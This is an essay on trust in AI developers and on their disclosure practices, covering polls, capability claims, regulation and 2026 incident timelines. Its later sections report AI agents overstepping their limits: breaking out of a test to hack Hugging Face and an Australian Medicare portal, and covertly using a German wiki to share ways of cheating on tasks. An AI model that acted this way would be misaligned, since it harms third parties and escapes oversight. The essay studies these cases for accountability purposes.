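Trust in the technology is also low, yet many people use it. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, asked 1,397 adults how often they could "trust the information generated by AI", and 76% answered "only some of the time" or "hardly ever", as Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI and that 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% must have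 done both. In 2002, O'Neill noticed that people who told pollsters they distrusted institutions still used their services every day, and she took this as a reason to doubt the polls. In Baier's terms, people who use AI now may be relying on it without trusting it, particularly when an employer has chosen the software.

Other questions measure worry. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of between 1,320 and 3,488 American adults, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up to join. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but the wording changed the size of the gap. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer it offered. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's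 daily lives, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

In its September poll, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but the question doesn't measure how likely they think it is. When asked which worried them more, more respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than AI agents acting on their own (33%).

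The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". These answers don't measure trust, since people can think AI is developing too fast without doubting the honesty of the companies developing it.

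Americans also have little faith in the government to supervise the companies. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, reports that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. But people who doubt the government can still want rules. In a survey conducted in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

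Independent oversight is one way to reconcile these views. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed the companies down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper arguing for outside audits, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies' own assessments or direct government testing.

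Attitudes toward AI differ outside the United States. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, finds excitement and nervousness almost equally common, often in the same people. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds distrust almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. In Africa, South America and Asia, net trust (the share who trust minus the share who distrust) averages about 50 points. American developers are no more candid with readers in Jakarta than with readers in Ohio, so much of this difference probably comes from something other than the companies' conduct. Trust levels, whether high or low, are therefore not good evidence of how much trust the companies deserve.

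### Would disclosure or audits change people's minds?

Bentley University's *Americans don’t trust the way businesses use AI*, from an earlier round of the survey with Gallup, reports that 57% of respondents said they would be less concerned if businesses were transparent about how they used AI. But respondents were predicting how they would react to an unspecified disclosure, and they might react differently to a report that a model had attacked a hospital.

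*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine whether trust in government, in AI companies and in the technology predicts support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. Separating the three kinds of trust is useful, but such a survey can find only associations. If people who trust the companies are less supportive of regulation, their trust may have shaped their politics, or the reverse.

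Audits could reduce trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 study in which Lassiter and Fleischmann interviewed professionals who audit AI systems. Auditors use many different methods, and they know far more about an audit than the people who read its results, which can weaken users' trust. The study's recommendations include monitoring the auditors themselves. Its evidence comes from auditors, so it doesn't measure how the public responds.

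The most relevant experiments are about people who use AI rather than the companies that build it. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran thirteen experiments in which some participants learned that a person or organisation had used AI for a task. Participants trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who said nothing, but they trusted people least when someone else exposed it. If the same pattern holds for incidents at AI companies, a company that discloses an incident will lose trust at first, and a company that hides one will benefit only if nobody finds out.

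Researchers could test whether it carries over by showing randomly chosen groups a developer's incident report, the same report with an auditor's confirmation, or no report, and then comparing their trust in the company. A better experiment would use reports from both a careful company and a careless one. Reports that raised trust in both would be good advertising, but they would help the public only if they made readers better at telling the two companies apart.

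### Why a short list of incidents can be a bad sign

An invented example shows how difficult that can be. Companies A and B both publish every incident they detect and have the following records for one year.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents the company detected | 8 | 1 |
| Incidents the company published | 8 | 1 |
| Incidents the company missed | 2 | 19 |

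A company's published incident count is its number of incidents multiplied by the share it detects and the share of those it publishes. Suppose company A has 10 incidents, detects 80% of them and publishes all it detects, for a count of 8. Company B has 20 incidents, detects 5% and also publishes all it detects, for a count of 1. A newspaper that compares only the published counts will conclude that A is eight times as dangerous as B, though B has twice as many incidents. B is honest but bad at detecting incidents, so it doesn't know about the 19 it missed. Its honesty makes the count more misleading, because nobody can catch it in a lie.

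Judging companies by the raw count also gives them a bad incentive. If B installed monitoring as good as A's, it would detect 16 of its 20 incidents, and its published total would rise from 1 to 16 even though its models behaved no worse. A could improve its apparent record by keeping fewer logs. Something similar happens in hospitals. In a 1996 study of nursing teams, Amy Edmondson expected the better-led teams to make fewer medication errors but found that they had higher recorded error rates. She attributed this to their nurses feeling freer to report mistakes.

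Readers can compare A and B fairly only if they know how much work each company's models did. Suppose A's agents carried out 1 million tasks and B's carried out 4 million. A then had 10 incidents per million tasks and B had 5. B's models went wrong half as often per task, but B still had more incidents in total and was much worse at noticing them.

The reader also needs some estimate of what each company misses. An outside tester could stage 50 harmless break-ins without telling A's monitoring team. If the team caught 40, its detection rate would be about 80%, and the eight real incidents it found would suggest a true total of about ten. Real incidents may be harder to spot than staged ones, so ten would probably be too low. Outsiders' discoveries offer another check. If victims and researchers independently found five of A's incidents and the company already knew about four of them, that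 would also suggest a rate near 80%. B detected only one incident, so any estimate for it would be very rough.

Finally, the companies must count the same things. One may list every blocked attempt to reach a forbidden website, while the other lists only break-ins that did damage. A useful report defines what counts as an incident and records how serious each one was and whether the company or the victim noticed it first. Prompt publication matters too, because a complete list that comes out a year late can't help anyone defend themselves.

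### Information that people can assess

O'Neill thought many demands for transparency leave out these extra facts. In the Reith Lectures she warned that publishing more can produce a flood of unsorted material that confuses people unless they can check and judge it. For example, a developer can publish a very long system card that doesn't help a hospital administrator decide whether to worry. She also feared that people who know the public will read their words may write evasively, which would make the published record less honest than the private one. An engineer who expects an incident report to reach the newspapers may leave out the awkward detail that explains what went wrong.

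One reply is that secrecy is worse. Most people will never read a safety framework, but specialists can read it for them, as METR did when it compared companies' published frameworks. A published statement also commits a company to a claim that a later discovery can prove false. With secrecy, outsiders couldn't tell company A from company B, or either from a third company that detected 50 incidents and hid them.

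O'Neill could accept most of this, because she regarded deception as a greater enemy of trust than secrecy. She objects to publication that gives readers nothing to test. No evidence could refute "We take safety seriously," but "Our monitoring caught 40 of 50 staged break-ins, and this outside body staged them" could be shown to be false, and someone could be caught lying about it. The second claim helps even a reader who has never seen a log file judge whether to trust the company. Part of that trust then rests on the outside body, which must also be competent, honest and reliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that such bodies have better incentives than the companies because their reputation depends entirely on accurate assessment, provided that somebody manages their conflicts of interest.

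To deserve trust, a company must also want readers to understand such information. Baier proposed that a relationship of trust is morally sound only if it could survive each side learning why the other feels able to rely on them. A company can openly say that it expects the public to stay calm because its reports are clear and its past warnings proved accurate, but it would lose the public's trust if it admitted that it expects calm because nobody will read as far as page 180 of a report.

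## What should a company say about what its models can and cannot do?

Most people outside a frontier developer learn what its models can do from a few sentences the company wrote. A system card may be very long, but usually only one line of it, such as a statement that the model falls below a weapons threshold, reaches a newspaper or a hospital's security team. That statement depends on choices made by the company's staff, and a reader who knows about those choices can judge how well the evidence supports it.

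### How a capability becomes a public claim

Companies usually start by setting a threshold, a description of what a model would have to do to count as dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, divides hacking ability into three tiers. A model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

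Before release, staff run automated tests that stand in for these abilities, since nobody can test the model on a real power grid. They also consider other evidence, such as human experts' attempts to misuse the model, and then ask whether safeguards reduce the danger enough. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI writes one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk, but the company's leaders decide whether to accept it. The system card condenses all of this, so readers see the outcome but not all the evidence behind it.

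Besides system cards for individual models, Anthropic publishes risk reports, due every three to six months, that assess all its public models and some internal ones together. Staff experts draft each report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, then approve it. So at both companies, the people who approve the public claims are also responsible for running the business.

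Even careful staff have to use judgment in this process. According to Samadi, Anthropic has admitted that ruling out some thresholds is getting harder and more subjective. OpenAI treats the results of a single effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts may later reveal more. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This is cautious, but it gives the same label to a model that has shown a dangerous ability and to one that only might have it. The company should state in the system card which is the case.

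### What the law makes companies publish

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. As worded, the rule covers exaggeration as well as concealment.

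Both California and the EU also divide information between the public and the regulator.

| | For the public | For the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (large developers) | The safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of the risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | Summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (most advanced models) | A summary of the training data, and summaries of the safety framework and model report where these help to assess or reduce risk | The full safety framework and model report, and technical documentation on request |

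OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework both as its framework under Californian law and as the public summary of its framework under European law. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The second exception makes sense for a company with limited staff, but customers may keep using the older model long after its successor is released.

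SB 53 doesn't specify how many trials companies must run or what they must compare a model with. The European code asks for more detail about the tests, but mostly in the report to the AI Office. A company can therefore comply with both and still publish a claim about its model's abilities that readers can't evaluate.

### Judging one sentence about weapons

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that the company's models do not meet its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The same report acknowledges that the models may give significant help to people who want to build such weapons, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out. A reader who saw only the first statement might conclude that the models give little help.

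Both statements can be true because Anthropic had changed the threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such people, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new wording is defensible, since a good textbook also helps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Mowshowitz finds the substitution of expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers no others. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants much stronger reasons when a model is about to cross one. Anthropic could have avoided misunderstanding by reporting the results under the old and new wordings side by side.

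To judge a sentence of this kind, a reader needs to know:

- the exact threshold, and when the company last changed it
- what the company compared the model with
- how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out
- how many trials they ran and what happened in them
- who ran the test, and whether the company could edit the results.

A company's choice of comparison can determine how much extra help its model appears to give someone trying to cause harm. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. If another company compared an identical model with everything on the internet today, including free AI models, it would find less extra help. The comparison with 2021 measures how far AI in general has raised the danger, while the comparison with today measures what this one release adds. Readers need to know which comparison a company used.

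How hard testers try matters because a model may refuse to answer a question it could answer. If testers ask a model how to grow a pathogen and it declines, they have learned only about its safeguards. To find out what it can do, they have to test a version without the safeguards, give it suitable tools and let it try repeatedly.

Sample size matters more than most summaries suggest. In a hypothetical uplift trial, 20 novices use the model and 20 use only a search engine. Eight people in the first group write a workable plan, compared with four in the second. The company could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points worse with the model to about 48 points better, so the result is consistent with the model giving no help or a great deal of help. A candid summary would report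 that twice as many people succeeded with the model, but that the trial was too small to show whether the model was the reason.

Complete failure can mislead in the same way. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred failures in a row, that upper limit falls to 3%.

Those who test a model can be more or less independent of the company that made it. METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on the companies it works with for access and computing credits, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. When METR staff reviewed Anthropic's account of misalignment in the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers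 kept all their conclusions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review opens with these terms, so readers can take them into account when judging it.

### Saying too little: the speed of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is plausibly the cause rather than, say, more computing power.

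In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

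Nobody can measure research speed to within 0.03, so Anthropic's public sentence presented a near tie as a clear result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company's main conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also objects to how Anthropic described the evidence on speed. That objection matters because an early warning is meant to alert people before anyone is certain.

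METR published the review on 5 November together with a broader study of the company's progress up to October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa's account of the study, a rate 1.3 times or three times the old one would not have surprised the team. On an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's main analysis gave a speedup of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR published these ranges with its estimate, and the August report should have done the same.

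At the start of November, Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The August sentence may still have been true when it was written, since the research had sped up in the meantime and the threshold also covers expectations. But a reader who had relied on "not yet" in August had less than three months' notice, and one who had read the private wording would have been much less surprised.

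Anthropic deserves credit for letting an outsider compare the two versions, since otherwise nobody would have known that they differed. The public still can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose where redactions affected its findings, and did so. A review can also improve the original document. After METR examined the same topic in Anthropic's February report, it expected the company to revise the public version, and it published its first and updated reviews side by side.

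### Saying too much: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

A company can also profit from exaggerating a danger, because a model that sounds too powerful to release also sounds worth buying. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

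Many researchers called the episode a publicity stunt. The full model was far less dangerous than the headlines had implied, but OpenAI had been more careful in its announcement. It called the staged release an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. The lack of observed misuse is also weaker evidence against OpenAI's fears than it seems, because machine-written spam is hard to identify and the delay may have helped people prepare. If OpenAI had stated in February what evidence would show that its fears were excessive, outsiders could have judged the decision in November.

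The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview involved a much stronger model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a leap in the model's hacking ability, restricted access to selected organisations and launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves and that it was unclear how much humans had contributed to the results. Wiblin responded to criticism of his own alarmed video about the model in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, and said he was "50/50" on the question.

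Government testers supplied some independent evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up at a time when AI hacking skill was already improving rapidly. But Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, stressed that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. So Anthropic and the sceptics were partly talking about different kinds of targets.

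In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examined all the public evidence its researchers could find. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguished discovering a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means writing an attack that works. The public debate had mixed the two together. Epoch found a real jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in discovery was unclear. According to a summary of the review on jc-aiwiki, organisations using Mythos had reported many more flaws than before, but they had also spent much more on looking. The increase alone therefore doesn't show whether Mythos made them better at finding flaws.

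Epoch also considered the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic alone had something extraordinary, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the capability is, since both companies could have a dangerous model and safeguards may have stopped the attacks people feared. Later tests made the general warning look more reasonable, because two newer OpenAI models had solved the well-defended Zero Energy network by December.

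On this evidence, Anthropic was right to announce a leap in exploitation, but it should have presented the gain in discovery as unproven. The difference matters to defenders because faster exploitation gives a hospital less time to install a repair once a flaw becomes known, while faster discovery means more unknown flaws will turn up. A hospital that prepares for the wrong one wastes money, and its managers may ignore the next warning if the predicted attacks don't come.

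### Being honest about ordinary limits

Users also need to know how a model fails at everyday work. When a model can't answer a factual question correctly, it may respond "I don't know" or give a wrong answer, which can look just like a correct one. To measure this, a company can take the questions the model didn't answer correctly and calculate the share that received a wrong answer rather than "I don't know."

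A company should publish both how often its model answers correctly and, on the remaining questions, how often it guesses instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 300, the first guesses 60% of the time and the second 5%, so the first gives 180 wrong answers and the second gives 15. A system card that reported only accuracy would give both models 70%, though a nurse checking a dose would be much safer with the second. The guessing rate isn't enough by itself either. A model that answered only 100 of the questions correctly and guessed on 10% of the others would still give 90 wrong answers.

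A single score can also hide how unreliable a model is. If a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each try, it will score about 97% when asked each question once. But if its mistakes are random, it will answer the same question correctly ten times in a row only about 74% of the time. A company could publish either figure.

For someone who depends on a model's work, a score that measures how consistently the model succeeds is more informative than its best result. For dangerous abilities, the best result over many attempts is more informative, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. A model that breaks into a system on 5% of its attempts will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 64% of the time. A company that reports its model's best result for usefulness and its average for danger will make the model seem both more useful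 and safer than it is, even if both numbers are accurate.

### Comparing companies' openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, is the best-known attempt to score companies on what they disclose. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies out of 100, which cover how it builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. The first edition covered ten companies, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

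The average transparency score had risen to 58 by 2024, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that it had dropped to 40. IBM scored highest, with 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each and disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduced those risks. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, scored in the middle. The index team suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little incentive to be very open. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, perhaps because business customers insist on documentation.

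The average score fell from 58 to 40, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because both the companies and the indicators changed between editions. Low-scoring companies explain only part of the fall, since the 2025 average would still be only about 45 without xAI and Midjourney. It is harder to tell how much of the remaining difference comes from new questions. The companies' effort also varied. Seven of the thirteen submitted their own reports, while the researchers had to prepare the other six, including Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

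Critics have objected to the design from the start. In 2023, researchers writing for EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, argued that many indicators reward companies for documenting commercial products rather than for openness that others can use for research. The index also counts disclosures without checking whether they are true, and it gives a point for environmental data the same weight as a point for risk. IBM's score shows that a company can be very open, but IBM doesn't make the most capable models and so has fewer dangerous capabilities to report. The latest edition came out before California's law took effect, and it covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

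### Models that never leave the company

The index scores each company on one flagship model that the public can use, which may not be the company's most capable model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic revealed on 14 August 2026 that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The company called it Model 2 and planned to use it only internally.

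According to figures Mowshowitz collects from the risk report, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A reader who saw only the general score would have missed the larger gain in the ability that mattered most for the company's research speed.

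Leaving out internal models can also mislead people about the whole field. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues from METR's data that Anthropic's internal models make it hard to believe that its progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone who knew only about the public models could still have argued this. Governments and hospitals planning their defences from public releases would have expected slower progress than the company could already see.

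Anthropic's disclosure was more than many companies offer, but it had gaps. The August report described the situation on 15 July, so its information was a month old when it was published. METR did not ask for or receive access to test the unreleased models itself, and relied on the company's records and interviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some powers over the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to internal models only "in some cases", when the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. It doesn't commit OpenAI to telling the public how well such a model can hack.

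In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that disclosure start before a large training run. A company could announce when it expects to finish, how much computing power it will use, which risk thresholds the model may approach, and who will test it and for how long. Details that might help thieves or saboteurs would go only to governments. For example, a company could publicly confirm that its security meets its own commitments, but tell only governments exactly how it protects the model.

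Belfield argues that publishing an advance forecast would take little extra work because companies need the information for their own planning anyway. He accepts that rivals could learn something from the dates and the computing power, and companies must weigh this against the benefit to everyone else. An advance forecast would also make a company's later claims easier to test. If the company predicted that a model would stay well below a threshold and the finished model came close, outsiders would know that the forecast was too low. A government that knew months ahead that a model might be unusually good at hacking could prepare its cyber defences before anyone, including the company's own staff, had the model.

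## How quickly did companies disclose the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, several companies had to explain things their models had done, including breaking into other organisations' computers. The public learned of one break-in within two weeks, but of two other cases only after more than three months.

These gaps can include up to three delays. The first is the time it takes the company's staff to learn of the event. The other two both start at that point, and are the time it takes to tell those affected and the time it takes to tell the public. These delays need different remedies. A company that takes eight weeks to notice a break-in needs better monitoring, and a stricter publication deadline won't help it. Telling those affected is also usually more urgent than telling the public. An agency with a security flaw in its website needs to know at once, but the public can usually wait until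 the agency has fixed it, because an early announcement could attract other attackers.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When those affected heard | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Between 9 and 21 July | Hugging Face told OpenAI | By 21 July | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | 24 May–22 June | Disputed: late June, or weeks before 4 September | No notice reported | 4 September | Outside researchers |
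| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Claude in cybersecurity tests | – | – | – | 30 July–9 September | Anthropic |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | July | – | About two months later | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Gemini at three companies | July or early August | – | – | September | Google, after a newspaper asked |
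| Meta's model at another company | – | – | – | August | – |

A dash marks a date missing from the accounts cited below. Australian and American dates sometimes differ by a day. For example, the agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Canberra.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test of hacking skill and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform that hosts AI models. They reached a limited amount of private data. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI described this as the most severe event of its kind that its models had caused. A timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

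OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, having failed to detect it, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. Wheatley writes that Hugging Face told OpenAI several weeks after the event, but the delay must have been shorter, because OpenAI had announced the break-in by 21 July, twelve days after it began. A full technical report followed on 26 August, the same day METR published an outside investigation.

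Twelve days is quick compared with the other cases. But Hugging Face already knew what had happened, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet for long. Its speed is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves when outsiders don't know about an incident, and the next two cases are better evidence of that.

### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

DseWiki, a volunteer-edited German-language site for programmers, had been largely dormant. In May and June, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share answers to their tasks and ways to cheat. Reuters reported that outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits, and the researchers' published analysis put the total at about 18,000 posts. According to Mowshowitz, the agents had been given ordinary web searches. Nobody had asked them to hack anything, so a company can't attribute their behavior to the unusual instructions in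 a hacking test.

The first post in OpenAI's German wiki breakout went up on 24 May, and the activity died out on 22 June. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August. They were searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents, with no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*. Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

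It is harder to establish when OpenAI found out. The company did not say in its statement, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). Reuters reported that officials had known for weeks, and unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI knew much earlier, before the attack on Hugging Face, because internet addresses belonging to the company visited the wiki on 21 and 22 June, just before the posts stopped. The timing is suggestive, but the visits show only that some person or program at the company opened the page, not that anyone with authority understood what the posts were. Only OpenAI's internal records could settle that.

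The dispute matters less for OpenAI's later decisions to leave the wiki out of its technical report of 26 August and its 31 August reply to members of Congress who had asked about similar cases. If officials had known for weeks by 4 September, they probably knew on both dates. Mowshowitz calls the reply a cover-up. Even on a kinder reading, OpenAI was asked directly and left out a relevant answer.

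*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the volunteers spent part of June deleting the posts. Some posts carried names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. The volunteers needed confirmation of who was responsible, and they needed to know whether it would happen again. None of the press accounts mentions any message to them from OpenAI.

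### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case has the best records, because the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an agent inside OpenAI, assigned to research medical spending, first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

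OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI described the weakness the agent had found, said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and offered a briefing.

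The government was responsible for some of the delay after that. Services Australia's security staff did not see the email until the following afternoon, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. News reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. Officials weren't confident that they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, according to *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune.

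Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the break-in himself at the United Nations in New York on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). He had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" to notify the government and had done so in an unacceptable way.

The data was of little value. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called it "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. The weakness the agent found in the site was a more serious risk, because a criminal could have found it too. From 18 June to 10 September, OpenAI held information that Services Australia needed to fix the weakness, though OpenAI's staff knew this only for the last four weeks.

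OpenAI's review also found activity involving three other Australian bodies: the health institute, New South Wales' crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026).

### Which delay was longest?

The wiki case needs two calculations because the date OpenAI found out is disputed. The first uses 22 June, the date of the later visit from OpenAI's addresses. The second uses 14 August, which assumes that "weeks" in the Reuters report meant three weeks.

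| Case | Days to detect | Days from detection to telling those affected | Days from detection to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | At most 12 | None: the victim told OpenAI | At most 12 |
| Wiki, if OpenAI knew on 22 June | 29 | No notice reported | 74 |
| Wiki, if OpenAI knew on 14 August | 82 | No notice reported | 21 |
| Medicare portal | 55 | 29 | 42 |

In the Medicare portal case, detection took 55 of the 97 days between the break-in and Albanese's announcement, longer than any other stage. Detection may have been somewhat faster, because OpenAI's staff had recorded the case by 12 August but might have done so earlier. If they did, they waited correspondingly longer to tell Australia. OpenAI could have shortened the delay by four weeks if it had written to Services Australia on 12 August, but the agency would still have gone nearly eight weeks without knowing about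 the break-in.

The main cause of the 103-day delay in disclosing the wiki incident depends on when OpenAI learned of it. If OpenAI knew in June, its monitoring worked tolerably well, and almost three-quarters of the delay came after it knew. If it learned in mid-August, four-fifths of the delay had passed by then. Stan's criticism that no monitoring system caught the agents fits the August date, while Mowshowitz's charge of concealment is strongest if OpenAI knew in June. Accepting both criticisms in full means blaming some of the same weeks on both failed detection and concealment.

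People inside OpenAI had foreseen the problem of slow detection. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Xinhua adds that the agent in the Medicare case ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. A company has reason to relax some safeguards to study a model, but it then needs to monitor the model more closely.

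Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents resulted from missing security controls and from models improving faster than the company expected. Many security experts put more weight on the missing controls and think basic ones would have prevented many of the incidents. The Australian case partly supports them, since Marles compared the site's protection to a fence that was not "particularly high". That criticism applies to Services Australia as well as to OpenAI.

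### Why did OpenAI wait?

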